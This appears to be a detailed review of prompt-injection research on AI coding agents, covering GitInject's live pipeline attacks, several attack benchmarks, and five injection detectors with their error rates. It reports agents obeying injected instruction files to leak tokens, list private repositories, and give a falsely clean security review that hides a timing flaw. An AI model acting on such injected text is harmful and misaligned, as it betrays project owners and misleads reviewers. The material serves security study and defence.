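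Other researchers have found the same weakness in different settings. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported a Codex vulnerability that relied on an injected AGENTS.md, and AIShellJack, a benchmark for coding editors, also plants its attacks in instruction files.

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two attacks outside GitHub, using Claude Code in workflows they wrote for GitLab and for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The instruction-file attack worked on both. But text in one location had a different effect on Hugging Face than on GitHub and GitLab, so platform details can change an attack's effect. They did not test GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo.

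### What five runs can establish

Five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues express this with the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it still gives a sensible range when every attempt has the same outcome. For an observed share p in n attempts, its limits are

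(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For five attempts this is 3.84/8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that failed five times could therefore have a true success rate as high as 43%. By the same calculation, an attack that succeeded five times could have a rate as low as 57%.

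These two ranges do not overlap, so the contrast between the description and the file is probably real even where the researchers made only five runs of each. The zeros for claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 are less conclusive, because an attack that succeeded one time in twenty would still fail five times in a row 77% of the time. At that rate, someone who opened 50 such pull requests would have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

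Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success. GitInject takes one to two minutes to set up and complete each live run, so testing one attack on one model would take roughly six to thirteen hours. That is feasible for a few important cases but slow for a large collection.

Repeating the same text does not show how a model responds to different wording. The researchers tested this on claude-sonnet-4-5 with ten paraphrases. All ten failed, which puts an upper limit of 28% on the attack's success rate, but the researchers did not repeat the check on the two models that resisted the files. A model that resists a fixed text five times may still give in to an attacker who keeps revising it. GitInject also has an adaptive mode, in which a second model rewrites the attack after each failure, and the researchers used it to develop one of the attacks on an OpenAI model.

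### Whether a stranger can start the agent

The attacks assume an outsider who can open issues and pull requests but cannot change the project directly. They also assume the agent runs on the outsider's contribution without anyone approving it first, which many projects do not allow.

Anthropic's component checks for write access by default, and Anthropic notes that its example review workflow does not review pull requests from forks of public repositories. The Claude results therefore show what the agent does once a project has let it read a stranger's change, not that any stranger can start the standard reviewer.

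Isbarov and colleagues write that every provider was vulnerable in its default configuration, but they changed the trigger in Google's workflow from the ordinary pull request event to the variant that receives the project's secrets. Google documents that option with a security warning.

The Cline workflow was more open because anyone could start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. In all five runs with gpt-4o-mini, the agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The same request failed against every Claude and Gemini model the researchers tried.

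*We cannot simulate AI security research*, a post by the GitInject team, argues that most reported injection attacks on workflows would not work in practice. Outsiders usually cannot trigger the agent unless a maintainer enables this, and "Almost nobody does this." Stolen credentials may also be of little use, because the default GitHub token is limited and leaked OpenAI keys are quickly detected and blocked.

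The post gives no count to support "almost nobody". The scan by Wang and colleagues fits that claim for Claude, which had few confirmed cases, but fits less well for GitHub's AI Inference, which accounted for most of the confirmed cases. OpenAI's labelling workflow is a prominent exception among large projects.

A maintainer can also unknowingly start the agent on an attacker's behalf. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes a case in which someone with write access asked Claude, in a comment, to look at a stranger's pull request. Claude Code Action then fetched the stranger's branch and loaded a settings file from it, which could start a program on the runner with access to all the workflow's secrets. The check on who triggered the agent did not prevent this, because the person who triggered it had write access.

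### Sixty-nine attacks in three simulators

Live runs are slow and cost money, so researchers usually test agents in simulators. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject with AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three simulators in which the agent calls a tool and receives a made-up result. AgentDojo contains 629 attack cases in four simulated application environments, and later researchers also took test data for detectors from it. InjecAgent tests agents on injections in the output of their tools. ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the tools.

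The researchers wrote ten attack tasks for pipelines. Six depended on something that exists only on a real runner, such as a token left on disk by an earlier step. Two worked in simulation, but GitHub's sandbox or the firewall would block them. The last two were controls that a simulator could represent properly. Combining the ten tasks with five models and two jobs (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build) gave 100 attack channels. The comparison covers the 69 for which all three simulators and a matching live run produced a result.

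The table gives the full results for the 14 attacks that worked in live runs and the 55 that failed:

| | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ToolEmu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks correctly predicted | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Working attacks missed | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Failing attacks wrongly predicted to work | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Failing attacks correctly predicted | 47 | 55 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 73.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

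Accuracy here is (4 + 47)/69 for AgentDojo and (0 + 55)/69 for the other two, which score higher only because most of the attacks failed.

Averaging the accuracy on working and failing attacks gives each group equal weight. AgentDojo correctly predicted 29% of the working attacks and 85% of the failing ones, for an average of 57%. The other two average 50%, which is no better than guessing. AgentDojo's lead is small and could be due to chance. Of the 12 attacks it predicted would work, 4 worked, and of the 57 it predicted would fail, 10 worked.

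AgentDojo's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers counted 80 successes in 100 live combinations, and AgentDojo missed 57 of them. Its miss rate was 71%, the same as in the later comparison, but its accuracy was only 42% because most of the attacks worked. The later version dropped 31 combinations, which alone cannot reduce 80 successes to 14, so the researchers must also have changed which live outcomes they counted as successes. This makes the later accuracy figures hard to generalise.

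The simulators missed attacks because their simulated runners lacked the files the attacks needed. A model might obey an injection and look for the stored token, but the simulated shell would return nothing, and the test would record a failed attack. AgentDojo also raised false alarms because it let a model read a variable that the real sandbox removes, or send data to a site that the real firewall blocks.

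The researchers met both obstacles while developing one of their attacks. Their first attempt failed because the token was not in the agent's environment, and their second failed because the firewall stopped the agent from sending the token out. The third worked because the agent posted the token in a GitHub comment. If they had tested with a stubbed-out runner, they would have had no reason to try this route.

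Live runs can also rule an attack out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding an instruction in the error log of a failed test, which another agent would read when repairing the build. That agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the owner's account. When the researchers tried the attack from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub omits information about forks that the workflow requires. They therefore dropped the attack from their results.

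The 71% miss rate is not a reliable estimate of AgentDojo's usual error in pipelines, because six of the ten tasks behind it rely on features that the simulators lack. Its Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88% even if the 14 working attacks count as independent, and they are not fully independent because the same few tasks recur with different models. Isbarov and colleagues also acknowledge that AgentDojo's developers did not design it to imitate a runner. Researchers can still use it to compare how readily models follow injected instructions, but that is only one part of what makes a pipeline vulnerable.

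### A reviewer persuaded not to report a flaw

The hardest attack to prevent uses deliberately flawed code and steals nothing. The researchers prepared a pull request for a web framework that added protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. The new code compared a submitted secret token with the correct one, but its deliberate flaw was that it stopped at the first difference.

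A comparison that stops at the first wrong byte takes slightly longer when more of the token's leading bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure the difference can guess the token one byte at a time. For a 32-byte token, this takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts under ideal conditions, compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible values for the whole token. A comment in the code falsely described the comparison as safe against timing attacks.

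The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to a separate security team. Claude followed them, describing the token handling as appropriate and raising only points unrelated to security. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, so the attack caused the missing warning.

A check on the agent's tool calls would find little wrong here, because the agent reads the code and posts a review, as its maintainers intended, and the review contains no secret. The instruction also resembles legitimate guidance, since large projects divide reviews between teams. A detector that reads instruction files would have to determine whether this division of work was genuine.

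A false argument can have a similar effect without an instruction file. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), AI reviewers accepted pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities under the false claim that the removed protections were useless or unnecessary.

The harm depends on what the project does with the agent's review. If the agent's approval is enough to merge a change, the flaw goes straight into the program. If the agent can only advise, a person still has to decide, although a clean review may make that person less careful. For projects that must accept outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend either having a person review the changes the agent approves or allowing the agent only to advise.

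### What the countermeasures cost

The defences range from a setting with no apparent cost to refusing outsiders altogether. The table summarises the researchers' assessment of each.

| Attack | Countermeasure | What remains possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the GitHub token through a pull request description | Stop the checkout step from saving the token, a one-line setting | Theft of other credentials, including the model's API key | None |
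| Stealing credentials through an instruction file | Remove shell commands from the agent's permitted tools | The file still steers the tools that remain | High if the agent needs a shell |
| Listing private repositories through an issue | Let only the organisation's members and owners start the agent | Attacks by members | Outsiders cannot use the agent |
| Running up the bill through a long description | Restrict authors and cap the length before calling the model | Many shorter requests | Large legitimate pull requests are rejected |
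| Suppressing a warning through an instruction file | Restrict the agent to the organisation's own authors | Attacks on projects that need outside contributions | No automatic review for outsiders |

The one-line setting is worth using in every project, with or without an agent. GitHub explains that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default, so an agent may be able to read what an earlier step left behind. Pillar Security found a saved token in the repaired gemini-cli workflow. The setting removes the saved token but does not protect the key that the agent's software needs to call the model. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, which would limit the damage from a stolen key.

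Restricting tools is the broadest single defence in the paper, but it doesn't stop the manipulated review, which needs no shell. Requiring a maintainer to approve each outside run stops every attack if the maintainer refuses, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. This requirement also means the project gives up fully automatic review.

Much of the table is based on reasoning about how the attacks work. When the researchers measured the effect of the strictest set of defences, the agent could no longer complete two of the five harmless review tasks. The loss can therefore be substantial, but its size in another project will depend on what the agent there has to do.

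Another approach is to let the agent read the stranger's code but take its guidance only from the project's main branch. Isbarov and colleagues consider a related step, deleting or blocking Markdown files in a pull request, but object that this would also reject legitimate documentation updates. Restoring the main branch's version of these files mostly avoids that problem, because a contributor can still propose a change to CLAUDE.md, but the agent does not follow it until someone merges it.

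Anthropic has built part of this into its component. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the fix for the flaw Tenable found restores the project's Claude settings from the branch that the pull request would change. Tenable reported the flaw in February, and Anthropic confirmed a fix in March. OSV lists 1.0.74 as the first safe version and Tenable lists 1.0.78, so the later version is the safer minimum.

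By late April, the component also restored the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder. An up-to-date workflow may therefore block the file attacks that worked on the two older Claude models. But Claude also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, and the component did not yet restore those, as mahangu (2026) pointed out in a change proposed to Anthropic's code that month.

This gap supports the researchers' main objection to protecting a fixed list of files. Vendors decide which files their agents load instructions from, and they keep adding more. For example, Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, though the researchers did not test whether an attacker could use it.

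For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic's *Security* recommends an approach that depends less on such a list, which is to keep the main branch in the top folder and put the stranger's files in a separate subfolder. It also warns that a lower-level version of the component neither checks who triggered it nor restores the project's settings. Maintainers who use that version have to add both protections themselves.

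## Attack benchmarks for coding agents

GitInject runs every attack in a live pipeline, which limits how many attacks its users can try. Other researchers have tested coding agents without the pipeline, using hundreds or thousands of attacks. In four such tests from 2025 and 2026, attack success rates ranged from 2.5% to 94.8%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest of the four tests, AIShellJack, which plants attack instructions in the instruction files of two coding editors. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) hides them in issues that a developer gives an agent to fix. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the instruction arrives in an error message from a running service. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin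 and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the fourth test, a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool in which people wrote attacks and revised them as they went.

| | AIShellJack | IssueTrojanBench | CARI | Public competition, coding part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex Desktop | mini-swe-agent, Codex, Claude Code | Models placed in prepared coding sessions |
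| Models | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Cursor's automatic choice | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 | Three general models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two specialised for code (Codestral-2508 and Qwen3-coder) | 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Place of the injected text | Instruction file | Issue or related material | Reply from a running service | Code comment, configuration file or pull request description |
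| Writers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Competitors (464 across all parts) |
| Success | Agent runs the requested command, even incompletely | No guardrail stops the attack | Agent completes the action | Agent acts and, in most scenarios, hides it from the user |
| Success rate | 41% to 84% | 66.5% | 94.8% in mini-swe-agent, about 60% in the two products | 2.5% |

### Where the text sat

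Liu and colleagues built 314 payloads from the Linux tests in Atomic Red Team, an open collection of commands that companies run to test their security monitoring. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each payload in an instruction file from a popular public collection, then asked the editor to refactor a real project according to that file. The test thus assumes that a developer has already imported a poisoned file. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the developer is also present in this setting, whereas in GitInject the file arrives in a stranger's pull request and the agent runs unattended.

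IssueTrojanBench puts the hostile text in the issue that the agent is told to resolve, so the agent has good reason to follow it. According to a post about securing Codex that shares the paper's title, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), the researchers made 696 variants of six issues in two Python projects, SymPy and requests. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* lists issues, comments, PDFs, websites, source files and image metadata as places where an agent could encounter such text. Hyrax (2026) reports that attacks through the software supply chain succeeded 96.6% of the time. Installing a package is a routine step for a coding agent, and the injected title in the Cline case also contained an instruction to install one.

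CARI requires a more powerful attacker than a stranger who can only open issues. The attacker must control something the agent interacts with while it works, such as another team's server or test system. Fu and colleagues built a small to-do list application in four programming languages and gave the agent an ordinary job, such as fixing a failed test. When the agent called the server, the server's error message contained the injected instruction.

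They also measured how much placement mattered. For three of their ten attacks, they showed the agent identical text in three places, with 15 trials for each combination of attack, place and model. In the task, they told the agent to look at the relevant place, so the model saw the text every time.

| Place of the identical text | GPT-5.4-mini obeyed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
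| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Server's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Trust levels alone do not explain this result. In GitInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that ignored pull request descriptions but followed instruction files. A server's reply is only data, yet the model acted on it almost every time. An agent repairing a failure probably uses the error message to decide what to do next. Wording may also contribute, because Fu and colleagues generally wrote their payloads as error diagnostics, which look more natural in a server's reply than in a project document.

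The competitors had less choice about placement because each scenario had one fixed place for the injected text. The 15 coding scenarios used copies of open-source repositories and conversations based on real coding sessions. Competitors could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

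### What counted as a success

Liu and colleagues wrote a program to compare the commands each editor ran with the commands in the payload. A partial match counted as a success, because an interrupted attack can still do damage and the test stopped each editor after three minutes. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and that the editors had carried out the whole attack in 89.6% of the successes. If that share also holds for the project with the highest success rate, 84.1%, the editor completed about 75% of the attacks there.

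Fu and colleagues counted only completed actions as successes. In the attacks that stole credentials, for example, a fake key had to reach a server the researchers controlled. CARI has the highest rate of the four even though its definition of success is stricter than AIShellJack's.

The 66.5% for IssueTrojanBench is the share of malicious issues that got past every guardrail, both the agent's and the model's. An attack that gets past them can still fail, for example because a command doesn't work, so this figure is not directly comparable with a completion rate.

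For an attack to count as successful, the competition usually required the agent to take the harmful action and conceal the attack in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the concealment. The second condition lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts across all parts of the competition, but the official attack success rate against it is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the official rate is 0.5%, and only 23.7% of its harmful actions also met the concealment condition, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to an unattended pipeline, where an attacker who steals a key has it whether or not the agent's reply mentions the theft.

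The success rate also depends on the denominator. Competitors could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall and 2.5% for coding. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8% overall. The attempts include much experimentation, whereas in the other three tests, researchers prepared their payloads before they started counting.

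### How much the agent's software matters

Test results conflict on whether the software around a model protects it. In AIShellJack, Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1% of the payloads in Cursor but only 52.2% in GitHub Copilot. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed 41.1% in Copilot and either 76.8% or 73.9% in Cursor (the paper gives both figures). Both editors ran commands without asking for approval, so the difference did not come from users rejecting commands.

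Fu and colleagues ran most of their trials in mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, and then repeated the Python trials in two commercial products. The attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code. Two of the ten attacks never worked in either product, and two others worked every time. Rewording three attacks that had mostly failed in the products raised their success rates from 0–13% to 33–73%, so the products' resistance had depended partly on how a request was phrased.

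By contrast, Singh and colleagues found in IssueTrojanBench that rejections came almost entirely from the models, and Hyrax's breakdown is consistent with this. Sonnet 4.6 let through 41.1% of the malicious issues in both Claude Code and Cursor, while GPT-5.3 Codex let through 84.8% in Cursor.

These findings are partly compatible, because an agent's software can change what a model does without blocking anything itself. Its standing instructions and choice of tools affect how the model interprets a request. But Sonnet 4.6 did not behave differently in Cursor and Claude Code, which suggests that this influence is not always strong.

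The 66.5% average is also hard to interpret because the model has such a strong effect. The benchmark has 4,176 runs, six for each of the 696 variants. Hyrax's averages fit six combinations of agent and model: three in Cursor, two in Codex Desktop and one in Claude Code. If so, four of the six used GPT models, which let through about 79% of the attacks. Giving the GPT models and Sonnet 4.6 equal weight would lower the overall rate to about 60%. Promptfoo also notes that the researchers used only two repositories and one task prompt, and that the results are not a ranking of vendors.

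Fu and colleagues tested whether developers could protect an agent by adding to its instructions. They paired each attack with a similar but harmless request, such as installing a package the project needed.

| Added instruction | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about unsafe messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning about unsafe messages | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
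| Explicit list of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Explicit list of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning did little to protect Claude. The list stopped most attacks, but GPT-5.4-mini refused or failed four out of five harmless requests when given it. The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the list, so it would probably do worse against attacks they had not anticipated. The list worked best against an attack that traps the agent in endless retries, because a rule against open-ended retrying rarely interferes with legitimate work. Both models resisted every attempt at this attack and completed every harmless counterpart.

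### From one try to a hundred

A low success rate per try offers little comfort if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 independent tries with a 1% success rate each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table also includes this calculation for the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and for coding in the competition.

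| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, all parts) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5% (all models, coding) | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Independence means that the result of one try does not change the chances of the next. Tries in real attacks are often not independent. Suppose that half of all agents fall for 2% of tries and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries against a randomly chosen agent has only a 43% chance of success, because more tries don't help against the second half.

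The competition shows such an effect. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scored scenarios. If they had spread these attempts evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others or attracted much less effort.

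An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Finding an attack that works on Opus 4.5 may take hundreds of tries, but reusing it takes only a few. The attacker can also search in private. Aikido and Khan both tested their attacks in copies of real repositories, where failed attempts would not have alerted the maintainers.

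Three of the four tests provide little information about persistence. Liu and colleagues ran each test once, and Singh and colleagues appear to have done the same, judging by their number of runs. Fu and colleagues ran 15 trials of each attack in each setting, which measures how reliably a given text works, but not how quickly someone could find a better one. The competition comes closest to measuring persistence, though its results combine beginners and experts, and a few skilled competitors had a disproportionate influence on them.

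### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

AIShellJack shows how much the results from a fixed list of payloads depend on wording. In a trial with 20 payloads, Liu and colleagues changed only the text around the malicious request. The editor Cursor carried out 15 of the original payloads and between 0 and 19 of the altered ones, depending on the wording. A benchmark that used one of the weaker wordings would have made Cursor look almost immune.

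The competition data can mislead in a similar way. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have given a success rate of zero, although competitors had broken the model in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 transferred much better, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

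This also limits the usefulness of the published attacks. To avoid helping real attackers, the organisers released 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A low score for one of those closed models on the public set therefore reflects how the organisers chose the attacks. They offer testing on the full collection on request.

Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are, because attackers who adapt can get past them.

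Fixed attacks can still show what people are attempting now. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 43 real attacks found on GitHub, which its researchers replayed once each on five models. Four models never complied, and the smallest complied with 8 attacks. For a model that resisted all 43, the Wilson interval allows a true compliance rate of up to about 8% on attacks like these. The result suggests that much of the hostile text now on GitHub is weaker than the researchers' payloads, but it does not suggest that the four models would resist someone who tested and revised an attack against them.

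The same caution applies to the figures that AI companies publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has evaluated its models with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, the competition's host. The attack success rate in such a test depends on how many tries the attacker gets for each scenario and whether the company's filters are active.

The competition's organisers disabled extended reasoning for most models and asked vendors to switch off their filters, but the outside evaluation of Claude Opus 5 kept auto mode's classifiers on. Comparing its 0.00% with the competition's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore does not show how much the newer model itself has improved. Measuring that would require the same attackers, number of tries and filters for both models.

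## Five detectors tested on agents' instruction files

In GitInject, most models followed a hostile instruction file because the agents' software gives these files the same level of trust as the operator. A detector that screened the files first could keep such text from reaching the agent. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TaintAWI, tested five detectors in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The detector that missed the fewest injected files still missed a fifth of them and flagged a third of the harmless ones.

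The attack exploits developers' habit of downloading instruction files shared online by others. Text in a malicious file steers the agent to import a package the attacker controls instead of a popular one, and the attacker's code runs when the developer runs the finished program.

The researchers collected 100 harmless instruction files from public repositories and made an injected copy of each by adding attack text at the beginning. Each detector then classified all 200 files. Comparing a detector's results on each original and its copy also shows how far the detector responds to the injection rather than to something else in the file.

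### Two small text classifiers

Meta and the security company Protect AI both offer free classifiers. Each is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, trained further on texts labelled harmless or malicious. The classifier splits a text into tokens, processes them in a single pass and returns a score for each label. It doesn't generate text or call tools, so an injection can't take it over, though an attacker can still look for wording that it scores as harmless.

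Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets used in training. The company added injections based on research papers, security competitions and users' feedback. On 20,000 prompts from other datasets, the classifier had an accuracy of 95.25%, a true-positive rate of 99.74% and a precision of 91.59%. These figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the classifier flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

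Protect AI also states in the card that the classifier works only in English and does not detect jailbreaks. The company advises against using it on system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, because it raises false alarms on them. The test used the classifier on instruction files, which are much like system prompts.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower target than the first Prompt Guard, which had three labels, according to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024): jailbreak, injection and benign. The injection label covered any outside document that contained embedded instructions. Meta dropped this label because the objective was "too broad to be useful", according to the second version's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would cause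 harm or is likely to succeed.

Meta also changed the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. On its private benchmark of English jailbreaks, AUROC rose only from 0.987 for the first version to 0.998 for the second, but the share of attacks caught rose from 21.2% to 97.5% at a practical threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. These results are for jailbreaks, which usually look quite different from a rule about which package to import.

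Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta tells users to split longer texts and scan every part. Protect AI's sample code cuts each text off after 512 tokens. Instruction files are often longer than that, so a project that adapts the sample would need to add splitting to scan the whole file. In this test the attack text came at the beginning, so a cut-off would not explain why a detector missed it.

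### DataSentinel: repeating a secret key

Some detectors make use of language models' susceptibility to injected instructions. The detector gives a model a random string, called the secret key, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being checked. If the model repeats the key, the detector passes the text as clean. If the key is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags the text.

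This method is called known-answer detection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, write the rule as follows:

x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s ∥ x)

Here x is the text, k is the key, s is the instruction to repeat it, g is the model, and ∥ means one text follows the other. The researchers use a key of seven random characters. An attacker may know everything else about the detector but cannot tell the model to repeat a key they have never seen.

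An ordinary model makes two kinds of mistake here. It sometimes repeats the key in spite of an injection, which lets the attack through, and it sometimes fails to repeat the key after harmless text, which causes a false alarm. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore train the model to be easier to distract with injections, the opposite of what one would want in an agent. Training minimises

βC − I

where C is the model's average loss on the key after clean text and I is its average loss on the key after injected text. The loss is high when the model considers the key an unlikely answer. Lowering C makes the model repeat the key reliably after clean text, and raising I makes it lose the key after an injection. The factor β sets the balance between the two aims.

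In each round of training, the researchers revised the injected examples to make them harder for the current model to detect, then trained the model on them. They tested the trained model on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, with 35,700 injected samples. The false-positive rate was close to zero throughout, and the false-negative rate was at most 7%.

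All of these tasks use ordinary prose. A harmless review or news story seldom contains an instruction, so the model is unlikely to omit the key. A harmless instruction file contains dozens of instructions, and any of them could lead the model to omit it.

### PromptArmor: asking a language model

The most direct way to use a language model as a detector is to ask it whether a text contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with general-purpose models and no extra training. If the model answers yes, it must also copy out the injected passage. The software then finds that passage in the original text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent receives the rest of the text, so a correct detection need not interrupt its work.

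On the tool outputs in AgentDojo, PromptArmor had false-positive and false-negative rates below 1% with each of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini). The agent also used GPT-4.1, and without a defence at least one of four attacks succeeded in 55% of the cases. When asked to look for injections, the same model could thus detect ones that it would otherwise have followed while working through the text.

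PromptArmor's results depend on the wording of its prompt and on the model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injected outputs when the prompt used the term "prompt injection" without explaining it. Adding a definition reduced the misses to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11%. PromptArmor has no threshold to adjust, because it gives an answer rather than a score, but adding the definition had much the same effect as lowering a threshold.

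The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models flagged 63% of clean outputs. When allowed to reason before answering, it missed 76% of the injected ones. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning. This suggested that a sufficiently capable model would solve the problem, at least for AgentDojo's attacks. For the instruction files, Wang, Jiang and colleagues used PromptArmor's standard question with GPT-5, a newer model than any of these.

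### PIShield: reading a model's activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token at each layer. These numbers are the model's internal activations. The last token's vector draws on all the text before it, because the model uses it to predict what comes next. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that at some layers this vector differs consistently between clean texts and texts with an injected instruction.

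PIShield runs the text through an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and takes the last token's vector, h, from one layer. A simple formula known as logistic regression then converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and PIShield flags any text that scores at least 0.5. Zou and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an added instruction, using Wikipedia and a public collection of prompts. They held back a fifth of the data to find the layer that best separated the two groups. The language model stays unchanged and does not have to generate an answer.

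PIShield took 0.03 seconds per check on average, compared with 0.75 for DataSentinel and 1.04 for PromptArmor. Across the paper's benchmarks, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. In the same comparison, DataSentinel flagged every clean text in two collections of long documents but raised almost no false alarms on short ones.

Zou and colleagues describe the signal PIShield detects as the presence of an instruction and acknowledge that it may flag data that legitimately contains one. By that description, PIShield should have flagged nearly all of the harmless instruction files.

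### What the detectors did with the 200 files

The table gives the error rates from the test. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the smallest possible number of file pairs in which a detector passed the harmless original and flagged the injected copy.

| Detector | Injected files missed (FNR) | Harmless files flagged (FPR) | Pairs in which the injection led to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
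| Protect AI | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 46% | 5% | at least 49 |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% | at least 35 |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% | at least 46 |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% | at least 68 |

PromptArmor and PIShield missed almost the same number of injected files, but PromptArmor flagged 34 harmless files, three times as many as PIShield. Some of PromptArmor's 80 correct alarms may therefore have had nothing to do with the attack. If it flagged the same 34 files with and without the injection, the attack text changed its result in only 46 pairs. By this measure, PIShield was clearly the best of the five detectors.

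Protect AI's classifier flagged three harmless files but none of the copies with an injection added, not even the copies of those three files. It had caught 99.7% of the attacks in Protect AI's own test, where the injections were presumably more like its training data.

Prompt Guard 2 caught 54 injected files. That may be more than its definition would suggest, since a rule about packages need not contradict any earlier instruction. DataSentinel may have missed files for a related reason, because a rule that applies only when the agent writes code gives the model nothing to do immediately, so the model can still repeat the key.

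PIShield's 11 false alarms are too many for most uses, but far fewer than one would expect from a detector that flags any instruction. It probably learned to detect something narrower. In its training data, the added instruction interrupted a passage on another subject, so the classifier may react to instructions that look out of place. That would reduce false alarms on instruction files, where most instructions belong together.

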